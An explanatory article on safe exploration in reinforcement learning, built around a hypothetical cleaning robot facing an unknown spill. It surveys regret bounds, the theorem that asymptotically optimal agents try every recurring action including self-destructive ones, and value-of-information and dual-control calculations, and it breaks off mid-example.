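# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how an agent can test the unknown without causing serious harm

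## What safe exploration means, and the case of the unknown spill

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without any of the trials doing serious harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions instead of from worked examples. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe the problem as training in the presence of unsafe states. Their examples include driving a mobile robot into a ditch and sending one's boss an embarrassing email. They study the hardest version of the problem, in which the agent does not know at first where the unsafe states are.

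The agent is the system that acts. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy, and learning means changing the policy so that the rewards add up to more. The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual objective as the expected value of the return,

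r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are single runs of the task. At the end of each episode, a reset returns everything to a starting state. A simulator's reset undoes whatever the agent did, but in a real office someone has to replace a carpet that the agent ruins.

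An agent normally starts out knowing neither T nor R. At each step it can exploit, taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, or explore, taking an action partly to learn from the result. An agent that only exploits may settle on the first tolerable behavior it finds and never discover a better one. Some exploration is therefore unavoidable, but the way common methods explore causes problems.

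### How ordinary exploration picks its actions

The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. The designer sets a small number ε, say 0.1. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best so far, and with probability ε it picks from all the actions at random, with equal chances. If one of five actions is disastrous, the random draw selects it in 2% of decisions (0.1 × 1/5). Over fifty decisions, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A smaller ε postpones the disaster but also slows learning. Experience offers limited protection because the random draw ignores what the agent has learned and can repeat an action that has already gone badly.

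Optimistic methods such as R-max instead assume that any action the agent has tried fewer than a set number of times in a given state will lead to the highest possible reward, R_max, at every step from then on. That makes the action worth R_max / (1 − γ), the highest value any action can have, so the agent seeks out actions it has not tried enough. This is an efficient way to explore a video game, but it is unsafe where some actions are dangerous, because an action looks most attractive when the agent knows least about it. The agent may damage the floor or injure people standing on it before it completes the set number of trials.

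Many newer methods replace a separate exploration rule with a bonus that the designer adds to the training objective. The agent learns to explore because it earns the bonus for varied behaviour, or for reaching states that a second neural network predicts poorly. The bonus measures novelty, not harm, so García and Fernández's general complaint that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions" applies here too.

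### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contains the best-known statement of the problem, which it lists among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper illustrates each problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office. In the safe exploration example, the robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

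In the wet mop example, the robot's objective may be correct. The harm comes from acting on too little knowledge, and a robot with accurate beliefs about electricity would behave well. If a robot instead knocks over a vase because its reward covers only cleaning, the designers gave it the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues add that cleverer exploration could do more harm than random exploration, because an agent that follows a coherent bad plan over many steps can get into more trouble than one that acts at random.

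They were also fairly hopeful, because it often takes very little prior knowledge to tell which way of learning is dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. In practice, engineers often hard-code ways to avoid catastrophes. A robot helicopter, for example, can have a routine that overrides its learned policy and gains altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. *Learning to Be Cautious*, by Montaser Mohammedalamen and colleagues, starts from the same concern, that designers generally cannot anticipate every situation or say what behaviour would best avoid a bad outcome in it.

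### The unknown spill

Suppose the office robot finds a puddle it cannot identify. Its job is to clean floors and it has a mop, but nobody programmed a rule for this liquid. The state in the MDP includes which chemical is on the floor, but the robot sees only a puddle, so several different states look the same to it. A task in which part of the state is hidden is called a partially observable MDP. The robot has five options.

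- It can mop up the whole spill. It does not know whether the liquid reacts with water or with the detergent in its tank, whether it gives off a harmful gas when disturbed, or whether mopping will just spread it. It will find out, but only after it has acted.
- It can test a drop, for instance by touching a corner of the puddle with a damp cloth. It does not know whether even that much contact is harmless, or whether a litre will behave as the drop did.
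- It can inspect the spill from a distance, with a camera or a gas sensor. Here the act itself is probably safe, and the doubt is about what the evidence proves. Plenty of clear liquids look alike, and the open bottle on the nearest desk may have nothing to do with the puddle.
- It can ask someone. It does not know whether that person can identify the chemical, how soon an answer will come, or what the spill will do in the meantime.
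- It can cordon off the area and leave. It does not know whether the liquid is safe to leave, and if the puddle turns out to be water it has closed a corridor for nothing. Unless somebody else investigates, it will know no more the next time.

Safety rules for people strongly favour asking for help over experimenting. The University of New Mexico's *Chemical Spill Response* separates minor spills, which staff may clean up themselves, from major ones. A spill is minor if it is under a litre, the chemical is known, and the person understands its hazards and has the right protective equipment to hand. A spill of an unknown chemical counts as major. Anyone who is unsure must also treat the spill as major and call the safety staff, and the guidance does not suggest that employees test the chemical themselves.

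Some researchers would hold the robot to the same rule. In a post introducing the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, Michael Cohen, who wrote it with Marcus Hutter, said that exploration isn't safe, so the agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted entity. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an agent can do some exploration safely. Once it has a good model of the world, it can look for places where it is uncertain about the result but confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. When he tries a new food, for example, he doesn't know how much he will like it, but he is quite sure that it won't kill him.

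The drop test is safe in Shah's sense only if the robot already has reason to hold that second belief. If it knows only that the puddle is strange, testing a drop is like taking a small bite of an unknown mushroom, which is not obviously safe enough. The robot could ask a person instead, but Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent may need to make too many exploratory moves, or make them too fast, for a person to check. It would have to judge for itself which moves are risky enough to refer to a person, and find something harmless to do while it waits.

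### What the robot can find out, and what it can undo

Evidence, such as a label or a laboratory test, may resolve the robot's uncertainty about what the chemical is. But even a robot that knows for certain it is mopping up bleach cannot predict whether the next stroke will splash someone's shoe, because that depends on chance. García and Fernández call the first kind parameter uncertainty, because some parameters of the MDP are not exactly known, and the second kind inherent uncertainty.

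*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a robotics paper, illustrates inherent uncertainty with a simulated ground robot that moves up, down, left or right in steps of 0.25 units. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability p. Otherwise it slips to one of the two neighbouring diagonals, each with probability (1 − p)/2. If p is 0.8, one move in five goes astray, even with a perfect map of every hazard. A map can still help the robot stay far enough from an edge that a slip does no damage. Exploration is therefore worth some risk only for the uncertainty it can reduce, and the robot needs safety margins to handle the rest.

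The standard objective, maximising expected return, largely ignores how much returns can vary. In an example by Heger, which García and Fernández reproduce, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises expected return picks the first to gain one point. But the first policy can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second never returns less than 310 + 2γ, so most people would choose the second.

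An irreversible action is also different from irreparable harm, which no later action can make up for. DeepMind (2017) illustrated an irreversible side effect with a grid world in which the agent, on its way to a goal, learns to push a box into a corner, where it stays permanently. Whether this matters depends on whether anyone wanted the box. Successful mopping is irreversible too, since nobody can put the spill back on the floor, but removing the spill is the purpose of mopping. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to defining safety as the ability to return from every state, because such a rule forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The errors that matter most are those that cause irreparable harm. The company can replace a scorched floor tile, but it cannot make up for a cleaner losing an eye to the fumes.

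García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning to cover the learning process, the later deployment, or both, because an agent can be safe in one and cause harm in the other. A robot that ruins three floors in training and never ruins another has a safe final policy despite the earlier damage. If it trained only on spilled coffee, it may do no harm in training and still end up with a policy that mops up acid. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend three separate measurements: how well the final policy does the task, how well it respects the safety limits, and the average rate of safety costs over the whole of training. The third hardly matters if all the training takes place in a simulator, but it becomes important if training moves into the real world, as they expect it will because simulators cannot capture things like human behaviour well enough. Their benchmark came out with OpenAI's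 *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments. The announcement set the aim of developing algorithms that are safe even while they learn, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any.

### A dispute over the definition

Researchers have disagreed about what "safe exploration" should cover. Around the start of 2020, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wrote two essays about this. The *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the second, *Exploring Safe Exploration*, as a clarification of the first. Shah had told Hubinger that in machine learning the term usually means that the agent does not make a mistake, even by accident. Hubinger thought this a poor definition and proposed "improving across-episode exploration" instead.

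The proposal rests on Shah's distinction between exploration within an episode and exploration across episodes. Suppose that each episode is one visit to one spill. Within-episode exploration is what the robot does during a visit to find out which chemical it is facing, such as reading a label before choosing a cleaning method. Ordinary training encourages this because a robot that reads the label earns more reward in that same episode. Across-episode exploration benefits later episodes. For example, the training algorithm has the robot mop an unknown liquid on visit 400 to see what reward follows, so that the policy will be better on visit 401. Designers have to add this behaviour deliberately, and it can conflict with earning reward in the current episode. Hubinger took current research on safe exploration to be about reducing that conflict.

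He objected to the usual definition because "accident" has no settled meaning. For an engineer looking at the system from outside, any unintended failure is an accident, and that covers most of AI safety. If an accident is a failure that the model itself did not intend, the word applies only to models that have intentions, and avoiding accidents just means building a more capable model. If an accident is behaviour that the training objective would score badly, the word covers every failure to cope with a new situation.

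Shah replied that he had been reporting the definition, not defending it. He agreed that it makes little sense for very powerful systems, because it depends on an engineer standing outside the whole system. He found it adequate for current work, where engineers want to train a self-driving car without a single collision and can use what they know to guide the training. He mainly wanted safety researchers to avoid giving an established term a second meaning. He also asked for an example of an accidental mistake that was not bad across-episode exploration, or the reverse. Hubinger declined, saying that the idea of an accidental mistake was too unclear for him to give examples.

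Whether epsilon-greedy counts as safe depends on the definition of safety. Hubinger argued that it is fairly easy to make safe on average. His reasoning was that if the policy is safe without the random actions and the environment is safe on average, the combination is also safe on average. Shah pointed out that it would still fail the usual definition, because a single random action can put the agent in a trap, a set of bad states that it cannot leave. Hubinger agreed and said he had meant only safety on average. That standard doesn't help much with the unknown spill, because an office can be harmless on average and still contain one puddle that no one should touch.

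Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, questioned the distinction. He predicted, though he held the view weakly, that the boundaries between episodes would blur and probably become obsolete, since humans learn well without them. The two sorts of exploration would then merge, and he was happy to call the result safe exploration. He also expected no sharp line between accidents and everything else. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but engineers would also like it to avoid motions that wear out its joints sooner.

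Hubinger granted that he had perhaps overstated the distinction. He still wanted to separate exploration that training rewards from exploration that it does not, whether or not there are episodes. One reason was that an agent that explores to serve its current goal has no reason to find out whether that goal is the right one.

Ray's description seems the closest fit for a robot working in a real office, because nothing resets the building between spills. A drop test helps the robot decide what to do about this puddle and teaches it something about the next one. If the test goes wrong, the damage is the same whether the robot ran it to decide or to learn.

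## Why trial and error alone cannot be safe

The robot could approach the puddle as a reinforcement learner approaches anything new, by trying an action and remembering the result. A small example shows why this cannot be safe in general. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent starts in a state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. One action leads to a state that always gives a high reward, the other leads to a state that always gives a low reward, and the agent can never leave either state. Since the agent cannot tell which action is which, no algorithm can guarantee it a good result.

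Suppose the robot's tank is empty and the cupboard holds two unlabelled bottles of clear liquid. One is floor cleaner, which lets the robot work normally and earn a reward of 1 every day. The other is an acid that permanently destroys its pump, so it earns 0 every day from then on. The robot can learn which bottle is which by using one of them, but if it picks the acid, it finds out too late to save its pump.

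Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, measure the loss as regret, which here means the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. If the acid is equally likely to be in either bottle, no algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2 after T steps. Over 1,000 days, the robot's expected loss is at least 500 of the 1,000 available points, even if it knows everything about the problem except which bottle holds the acid.

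Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), credits the example to Marcus Hutter's 2005 work and states the result without using probabilities. The robot is in one of two possible worlds, and its regret after T days depends on which one.

| | The left bottle holds the acid | The right bottle holds the acid |
|---|---|---|
| Robot uses the left bottle | T | 0 |
| Robot uses the right bottle | 0 | T |

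Whichever bottle the robot uses, its regret is T in one of the worlds. Learning theorists call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning its average regret per step shrinks to zero. Reinforcement learning in general is not learnable by that standard.

The robot could leave both bottles alone. It would keep its pump but earn nothing, so its regret would be T in both worlds. It could also dip a cloth into one of the bottles, but it has never tried that either, and any reason to think that a damp cloth is safer than a full tank would have to come from something other than trial and error.

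### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Many learning algorithms come with a proof that their regret is sublinear. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of these proofs assume, openly or not, that no single mistake is too harmful.

Resets are the simplest way to make that true. If someone replaces the pump at the end of every ten-day episode, the robot loses at most 10 points by using the acid. It uses the other bottle from then on, and its average loss per day shrinks towards zero. Resets are realistic in a simulator, and for damage that the company can repair between episodes.

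Other proofs assume a limit on the loss from any one step. If the agent loses at most 5 points per mistake and makes 100 mistakes before it has learned its task, it loses at most 500 points, which is negligible over a million steps. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, notes that even work on safe reinforcement learning typically assumes a limit on how badly the agent can break a safety rule in one step. But a limit per step is not enough by itself, because the robot never loses more than 1 point a day to the acid but keeps losing that much forever. The proofs must also assume that the effects of a mistake end or that the agent can undo them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves two impossibility results about learning with irreparable losses and nobody to ask.

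Even when these assumptions hold, sublinear regret is a weak safety guarantee. It allows any number of mistakes as long as the average loss goes to zero. A robot that burned someone on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have burned 100 people by day 10,000, but it would still meet the standard because the burns become steadily rarer.

Much of the theory relies on ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Osband and Van Roy call an MDP "ergodic" if this is possible under every policy, and "communicating" if, for each pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. Other researchers use "ergodic" for this weaker condition. Under either definition, no state traps the agent, because it can always get back to the good states. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) explain that regret guarantees need some condition of this kind because the agent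 might otherwise be in a state from which it can never reach the best rewards.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a delivery robot to show how averages can mislead when the assumption is false. The robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where on average one trip in a hundred ends with somebody destroying the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. For a single trip, the direct route has the higher average score, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and because a destroyed robot earns nothing more, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards.

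Whether an environment is ergodic also depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose the robot splashes acid in a cleaner's eye, permanently damaging the cleaner's sight, then drives back to its charger and works normally the next day. If the state records only the robot's position and the condition of the floor, the robot can return to every earlier state, so the model is ergodic. Adding the cleaner's eyesight to the state makes the model non-ergodic, because the robot can't undo the injury. A proof that assumes ergodicity therefore gives no protection against permanent harm that the state doesn't record.

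### An agent that tries everything

Another way to keep the guarantees is to ignore past mistakes and require only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Plaut and Liévano-Karim note that this standard is so forgiving that an agent that has entered Hell meets it, because every action there is equally good. Even this standard is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, the fuller version of the paper behind Cohen's advice to leave exploration to a trusted entity.

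Their setting is much broader than an MDP. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, both of which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment never resets. The only restriction on the environment is that its probabilities are computable, meaning that a computer program could calculate them to any accuracy.

The value V(h) of the agent's policy after a history h is its expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V⋆(h) is the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap

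V⋆(h) − V(h)

goes to zero with probability 1 as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Both values start from the history as it actually went, mistakes included. Once the acid has destroyed the pump, V⋆ and V are both 0, so the gap is closed.

The theorem needs one assumption, called No Heaven, which is that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1. This means that nothing the agent can do will bring near-perfect rewards forever, though it may still receive perfect rewards at times, even infinitely often. The theorem needs this assumption because an agent already getting near-perfect rewards could safely stop exploring, as nothing else could be much better.

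The theorem also requires a precise definition of when the agent could cause an event. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps coming up and a fixed procedure, taking a set number of steps, would cause the event with at least some probability ε > 0 each time the agent carried it out in that situation. For example, unknown puddles might keep appearing in the office, and pouring bleach on one might have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion that destroys the robot. If no such situation and procedure exist, Cohen and colleagues say that the event "becomes inaccessible".

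The main step of the proof is the Try Everything lemma. It applies to any situation that keeps recurring and any fixed-length procedure that a computer program could specify. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out that procedure in that situation infinitely many times. The lemma is proved by contradiction, and the bleach example illustrates the argument for a one-step procedure.

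1. Suppose that the robot pours bleach on unknown puddles 40 times, with poor results, and never does so again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the 41st time, after which every reward is perfect forever. This world is computable, and it fits everything the robot has seen.
3. In the second world, each new puddle is a chance of perfect rewards, so V⋆ is 1 whenever one appears. But the robot never takes the chance, so its experience is the same as in the real world. By the No Heaven assumption, its own value V stays below 1 by some margin.
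4. The gap therefore never closes in the second world. But a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to close the gap in every computable world, so the robot cannot be one.

The same reasoning applies to stopping after any other number of attempts, so the robot never stops for good. Cohen and colleagues extend the result to longer procedures one step at a time.

To prove the theorem, suppose an event is accessible infinitely often. The agent then carries out the procedure that could cause it infinitely many times. After N separate attempts, the chance that the event still has not happened is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000, and it goes to zero as N grows. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents,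 where every event either happens or stops being "regularly" accessible, meaning that the opportunities no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's own destruction. Either the agent is destroyed, or it loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They admit that the word would be wrong for a chess program, which never had the opportunity, but argue that for an advanced agent acting in the real world, losing it would mean a huge loss of ability. Since the theorem covers any event, it applies equally to blinding a cleaner or burning down the building, and it can be good for those events to be "inaccessible". If the company locks away the bleach and everything that could start a fire, the robot can meet the theorem's conditions without anyone getting hurt. But people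 would then be safe because of the lock, since the robot would still try everything within its reach.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps when the environment contains them. Sublinear regret is a demanding standard, since it requires the agent to do as well as was possible from the very beginning. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but Cohen and colleagues show that it still leads to destruction or incapacitation. Leike's thesis had already argued, in a formulation it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Leike's reason was that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case there is treasure inside.

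Asymptotic optimality leads to sublinear regret only if mistakes are recoverable. Leike and three colleagues define this condition in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). In a recoverable environment, an agent can follow the worst possible policy for a long time, switch to the best one, and from then on have prospects nearly as good as if it had followed the best policy all along. The thesis proves that, with suitable discounting, an agent that is asymptotically optimal on average also has sublinear regret in such an environment.

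### Relaxing the theorem's demands

The theorem applies to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance and must become optimal in the limit. A robot does not have to be designed to meet both conditions.

A reader of the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that the result covers even universes where the laws of physics suddenly change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the reader said, so they can act optimally without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure it won't, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force them either to give up knowledge or to destroy themselves.

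The proof does depend on a world in which the 41st dose of bleach brings paradise, and a robot that rules out such worlds can stop at 40. But ruling them out does not solve the problem of the two bottles, because both of its possible worlds are ordinary. The robot needs a way to tell those two worlds apart without a potentially fatal trial. If it knows that the acid turns test paper red, and that dipping the paper is harmless in both bottles, it can find the cleaner with one strip of paper.

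Another reader asked why an agent should aim for optimality in the limit when it could be Bayes-optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the actions with the highest expected reward given its beliefs, so it need not try everything and may stop exploring once further tests no longer seem worthwhile. But how cautious it is depends on its starting beliefs, and Cohen pointed out that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of them. According to the thesis, even doing nothing can be almost the best policy under certain starting beliefs. A Bayes-optimal robot will leave the bleach alone only if its beliefs give pouring it a lower expected reward than the alternatives. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which aims only to do at least as well as a mentor who explores for it.

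An agent that gives up optimality can still be unsafe. For example, epsilon-greedy is not asymptotically optimal in general environments, because its random choices can miss very rare events, but it can still pick a disastrous action within its first fifty decisions.

The theorem also sets no deadline for dangerous tests. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on any finite number of steps, so a robot could put off every dangerous test until after the end of its planned service life and still qualify. Existing agents do not wait that long. Cohen and colleagues ran three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal on a 10 × 10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into traps. Traps were so common, though, that the experiment gives little idea of how long such an agent would last in an office with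 one dangerous puddle.

### Knowledge that could break the impasse

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort the usual ways out into recoverable errors, prior knowledge and outside help. For the robot and its puddle, these could take several forms:

- If the robot knows how fast an effect can grow with the amount of liquid, a harmless drop tells it something about a litre.
- A label, a gas sensor or a record of what the building stores may identify the liquid before the robot touches it.
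- A sealed tray or a reliable way to neutralise the liquid can keep the results of a test small enough to undo.
- A separate count of harm, with a limit on it, tells the robot which results to avoid and how many of them its training may cause.
- A model that indicates where its own predictions are unreliable lets the robot assume the worst in those places.
- If the robot knows one safe thing to do, such as cordoning off the area, it never has to gamble just because it is unsure.
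- A person who recognises the danger can tell the robot what to avoid, so that it doesn't have to find out by experience.

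## Deciding whether a test is worth its risk

If the robot has some knowledge of this kind, even just rough odds on what the puddle contains, it can weigh the harm a drop test might cause against its possible benefit. Amodei and colleagues describe safe exploration as ensuring that exploratory actions do not lead to harm that outweighs the long-term value of exploring.

Decision theorists measure the gain from a test as the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it decides. To calculate this value, the agent works out the expected result of its best action for each thing it might learn, then averages those results, weighting each by how likely it is to learn that thing. It then subtracts the expected result of the best action it could choose without the test.

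We can work through the spill example with invented numbers. The liquid is harmless with probability 0.9 and reactive with probability 0.1. Mopping up a harmless spill earns 10 points, and mopping up a reactive one loses 1,000. Cordoning off the area earns 0 either way. Testing a drop loses 1 point for the time it takes, plus 5 more if the drop reacts and marks the floor. We assume for now that the test is always right, so the robot mops after a clean result and cordons off the area after a reaction.

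| | Harmless (0.9) | Reactive (0.1) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop at once | +10 | −1,000 | −91 |
| Cordon off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test a drop, then act on the result | +9 | −6 | +7.5 |

Without the test, the robot's best choice is to cordon off the area and score 0. With the test, its expected score is 7.5 points. If the robot could learn what the liquid was without losing any points, its expected score would be 9. The value of perfect information is therefore 9 points, and no test of this liquid can be worth more.

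Information has value only if it might change what the robot does. If the robot will cordon off the area whatever the drop does, it just loses 1 point or 6 by running the test. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with consistent beliefs and preferences always prefers to collect free evidence, which can't worsen its prospects because it can still take whatever action it would have taken without looking. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good's theorem covers reading a label already in view, but not touching an unknown chemical, because touching it could do harm.

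### How wrong the test can be

Real tests sometimes miss. Let f be the probability that a drop of a reactive spill looks clean. The robot then mops, and loses 1,000 points instead of the 5 it would have lost if the drop had reacted. The expected result of testing and then acting on the result becomes

0.9 × 10 − 1 − 0.1 × [(1 − f) × 5 + f × 1,000] = 7.5 − 99.5f.

This reaches zero when f is about 7.5%. With these numbers, the robot would do better to cordon off the area without testing than to rely on a test that catches nine reactive spills out of ten.

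Suppose the robot has already run the test and the drop looked clean. Mopping is then worth more than cordoning off if 9 − 100f is above zero, so f must be below 9%. This limit is higher than the one for starting the test because the robot can no longer avoid what it lost by testing. If f is 8%, the robot should not start the test, because the whole plan has an expected result of −0.46. But if it has already run the test and seen a clean drop, mopping is worth about 1.1 points on average. Above 9%, even a clean result doesn't justify mopping, so the test can't change the robot's decision.

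The second limit can also be understood in terms of the robot's beliefs. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, mopping is worthwhile only if the chance that the liquid is reactive is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. The robot initially puts that chance at 10%, so the test has to cut the odds roughly tenfold.

An accurate test can still be dangerous. Suppose the test never misses, but touching a reactive spill with a damp cloth has a probability g of setting off the whole puddle and causing the full loss of 1,000. The expected result is 7.5 − 99.5g, so the limit on g is again about 7.5%. The formula is the same because a reactive spill again loses the robot 1,000 points instead of 5, this time with probability g. However, a robot that doubts a clean result can still decide not to mop, whereas it can't back out once the test has set off the puddle.

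A test that might either set off a reactive spill or fail to detect it is worth running only if the combined probability of these faults is below 7.5%. If the test has a 4% chance of setting off the spill and, when it doesn't, a 4% chance of missing it, the combined probability is 7.84%. The test is then not worth running, though either fault alone would be acceptable. Inspecting the spill with a camera removes the danger of contact, but the camera may still miss a reactive spill.

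These limits also depend on the size of the harm. If the designers count an injury to a cleaner as −10,000 instead of −1,000, the largest acceptable miss rate falls from 7.5% to 0.75%.

### Testing more than once

The robot could try to make up for a poor test by repeating it. Suppose each drop misses a reactive spill 20% of the time, which makes a single test useless. If the misses are independent, two drops both miss 4% of the time and three all miss 0.8% of the time. If the robot stops as soon as a drop reacts, a plan with up to two drops is worth 2.6 points and a plan with up to three is worth about 4.9, after subtracting the points lost to the extra drops. A fourth drop would lose slightly more points than it gains.

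But the misses may have a common cause. The liquid might react with the detergent in the robot's tank but not with the plain water on the cloth, or it might react only in amounts larger than a drop. The second drop will then look clean for the same reason as the first. If no drop can reveal one in ten reactive spills, f never falls below 10%, and the robot should not mop however many clean drops it has seen. It would learn more from a different test, such as a strip of indicator paper. Each extra drop also means touching the puddle again, which adds risk where contact is dangerous.

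### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control, the idea that an agent should choose its actions partly for what it will learn from them. A controller of an unfamiliar system must both steer it and find out how it responds, and the best action for one job may be bad for the other. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, identify dual control with what machine learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary adaptive controller, which learns from past observations, a dual controller also takes future observations into account.

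Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of an action into three parts. The first is the cost if everything goes as predicted. The second, which they call caution, is the cost of acting under uncertainty that the controller cannot reduce. The third, probing, is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions. An informative action lowers this third cost.

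Bar-Shalom and Tse tested this in simulation on a system with a single control dial. The controller had two moves to keep a quantity near zero while a steady push drove it upwards. In one of the seven cases, the controller's best estimate of the dial's effect was zero, so turning it was as likely to hurt as to help. Four other controllers therefore left the dial alone on the first move, and their average loss was 24.10. The controller that anticipated learning turned the dial to find out its effect, and its loss was 18.70, against 17.60 for the best possible first move. In the other six cases it did slightly worse than a simple cautious controller. Bar-Shalom and Tse attributed this partly to the short horizon and partly to the other controllers moving the dial anyway in those cases and learning by accident.

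Caution without probing can stop learning altogether. In a formula that Klenske and Hennig give for a cautious controller, the size of the action is

aμx / (U + σ² + μ²),

where x is the distance from the target, a is how much of that distance carries over to the next step, μ is the estimated effect of the control, σ² is the uncertainty about that effect, and U is the cost of acting. When σ² is very large, the action is close to zero. But an action close to zero reveals almost nothing about the control, so σ² stays large and the controller goes on doing nothing. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. A robot that cordons off every unfamiliar puddle is in the same position, because nothing it does will ever give it a reason to stop.

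### Why exact planning is rarely possible

The spill example is easy to work out because it has one test with two possible results, followed by one decision. In a longer task, the robot would have to consider what it might believe after every possible sequence of actions and results. With five possible actions at each step and two possible results for each, the number of sequences grows tenfold per step, reaching ten billion after ten steps.

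Researchers put this into the standard framework by adding the agent's beliefs to the state. The result is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its best policy is called Bayes-optimal. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track who brakes a few times early on to learn how slippery it is, even though this slows the first run. But as *EUBRL* (2025) explains, there are usually too many combinations of state and belief to list, and the agent must recalculate its beliefs at every new state.

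Even tiny problems are hard to solve exactly. Klenske and Hennig show that for a system with one unknown number and two steps, the expected cost of the first action has no exact formula, although a computer can estimate it by sampling. The theory is still incomplete for simple systems. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) study a system whose output depends linearly on its input, with bell-curve noise. To prove that their planning methods converge, they replace the noise with a simpler random variable that has the same mean and variance, but they leave open how close the resulting policies are to the best ones for the original problem. In 1963, Feldbaum called approximate methods the most important problem for the immediate future, as quoted in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

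In one common approximation, the agent plans as if its beliefs will never change, then updates them after each real step and plans again. This takes far less computation, but it ignores the value of information. A robot planning this way expects to be just as unsure after the drop test as before, so it values the test at −1.5, the average loss from running it.

### An agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues use an example with two actions to show why a Bayes-optimal agent would explore at first and later stop. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step, and the remaining 1/4 to later starting times, with less for each later one. The discount factor is 0.9, and the values below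 are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1.

If the agent always takes the safe action, its value is 0.5. If it tries the other action once at the start, and goes back to the safe one if that fails, its value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

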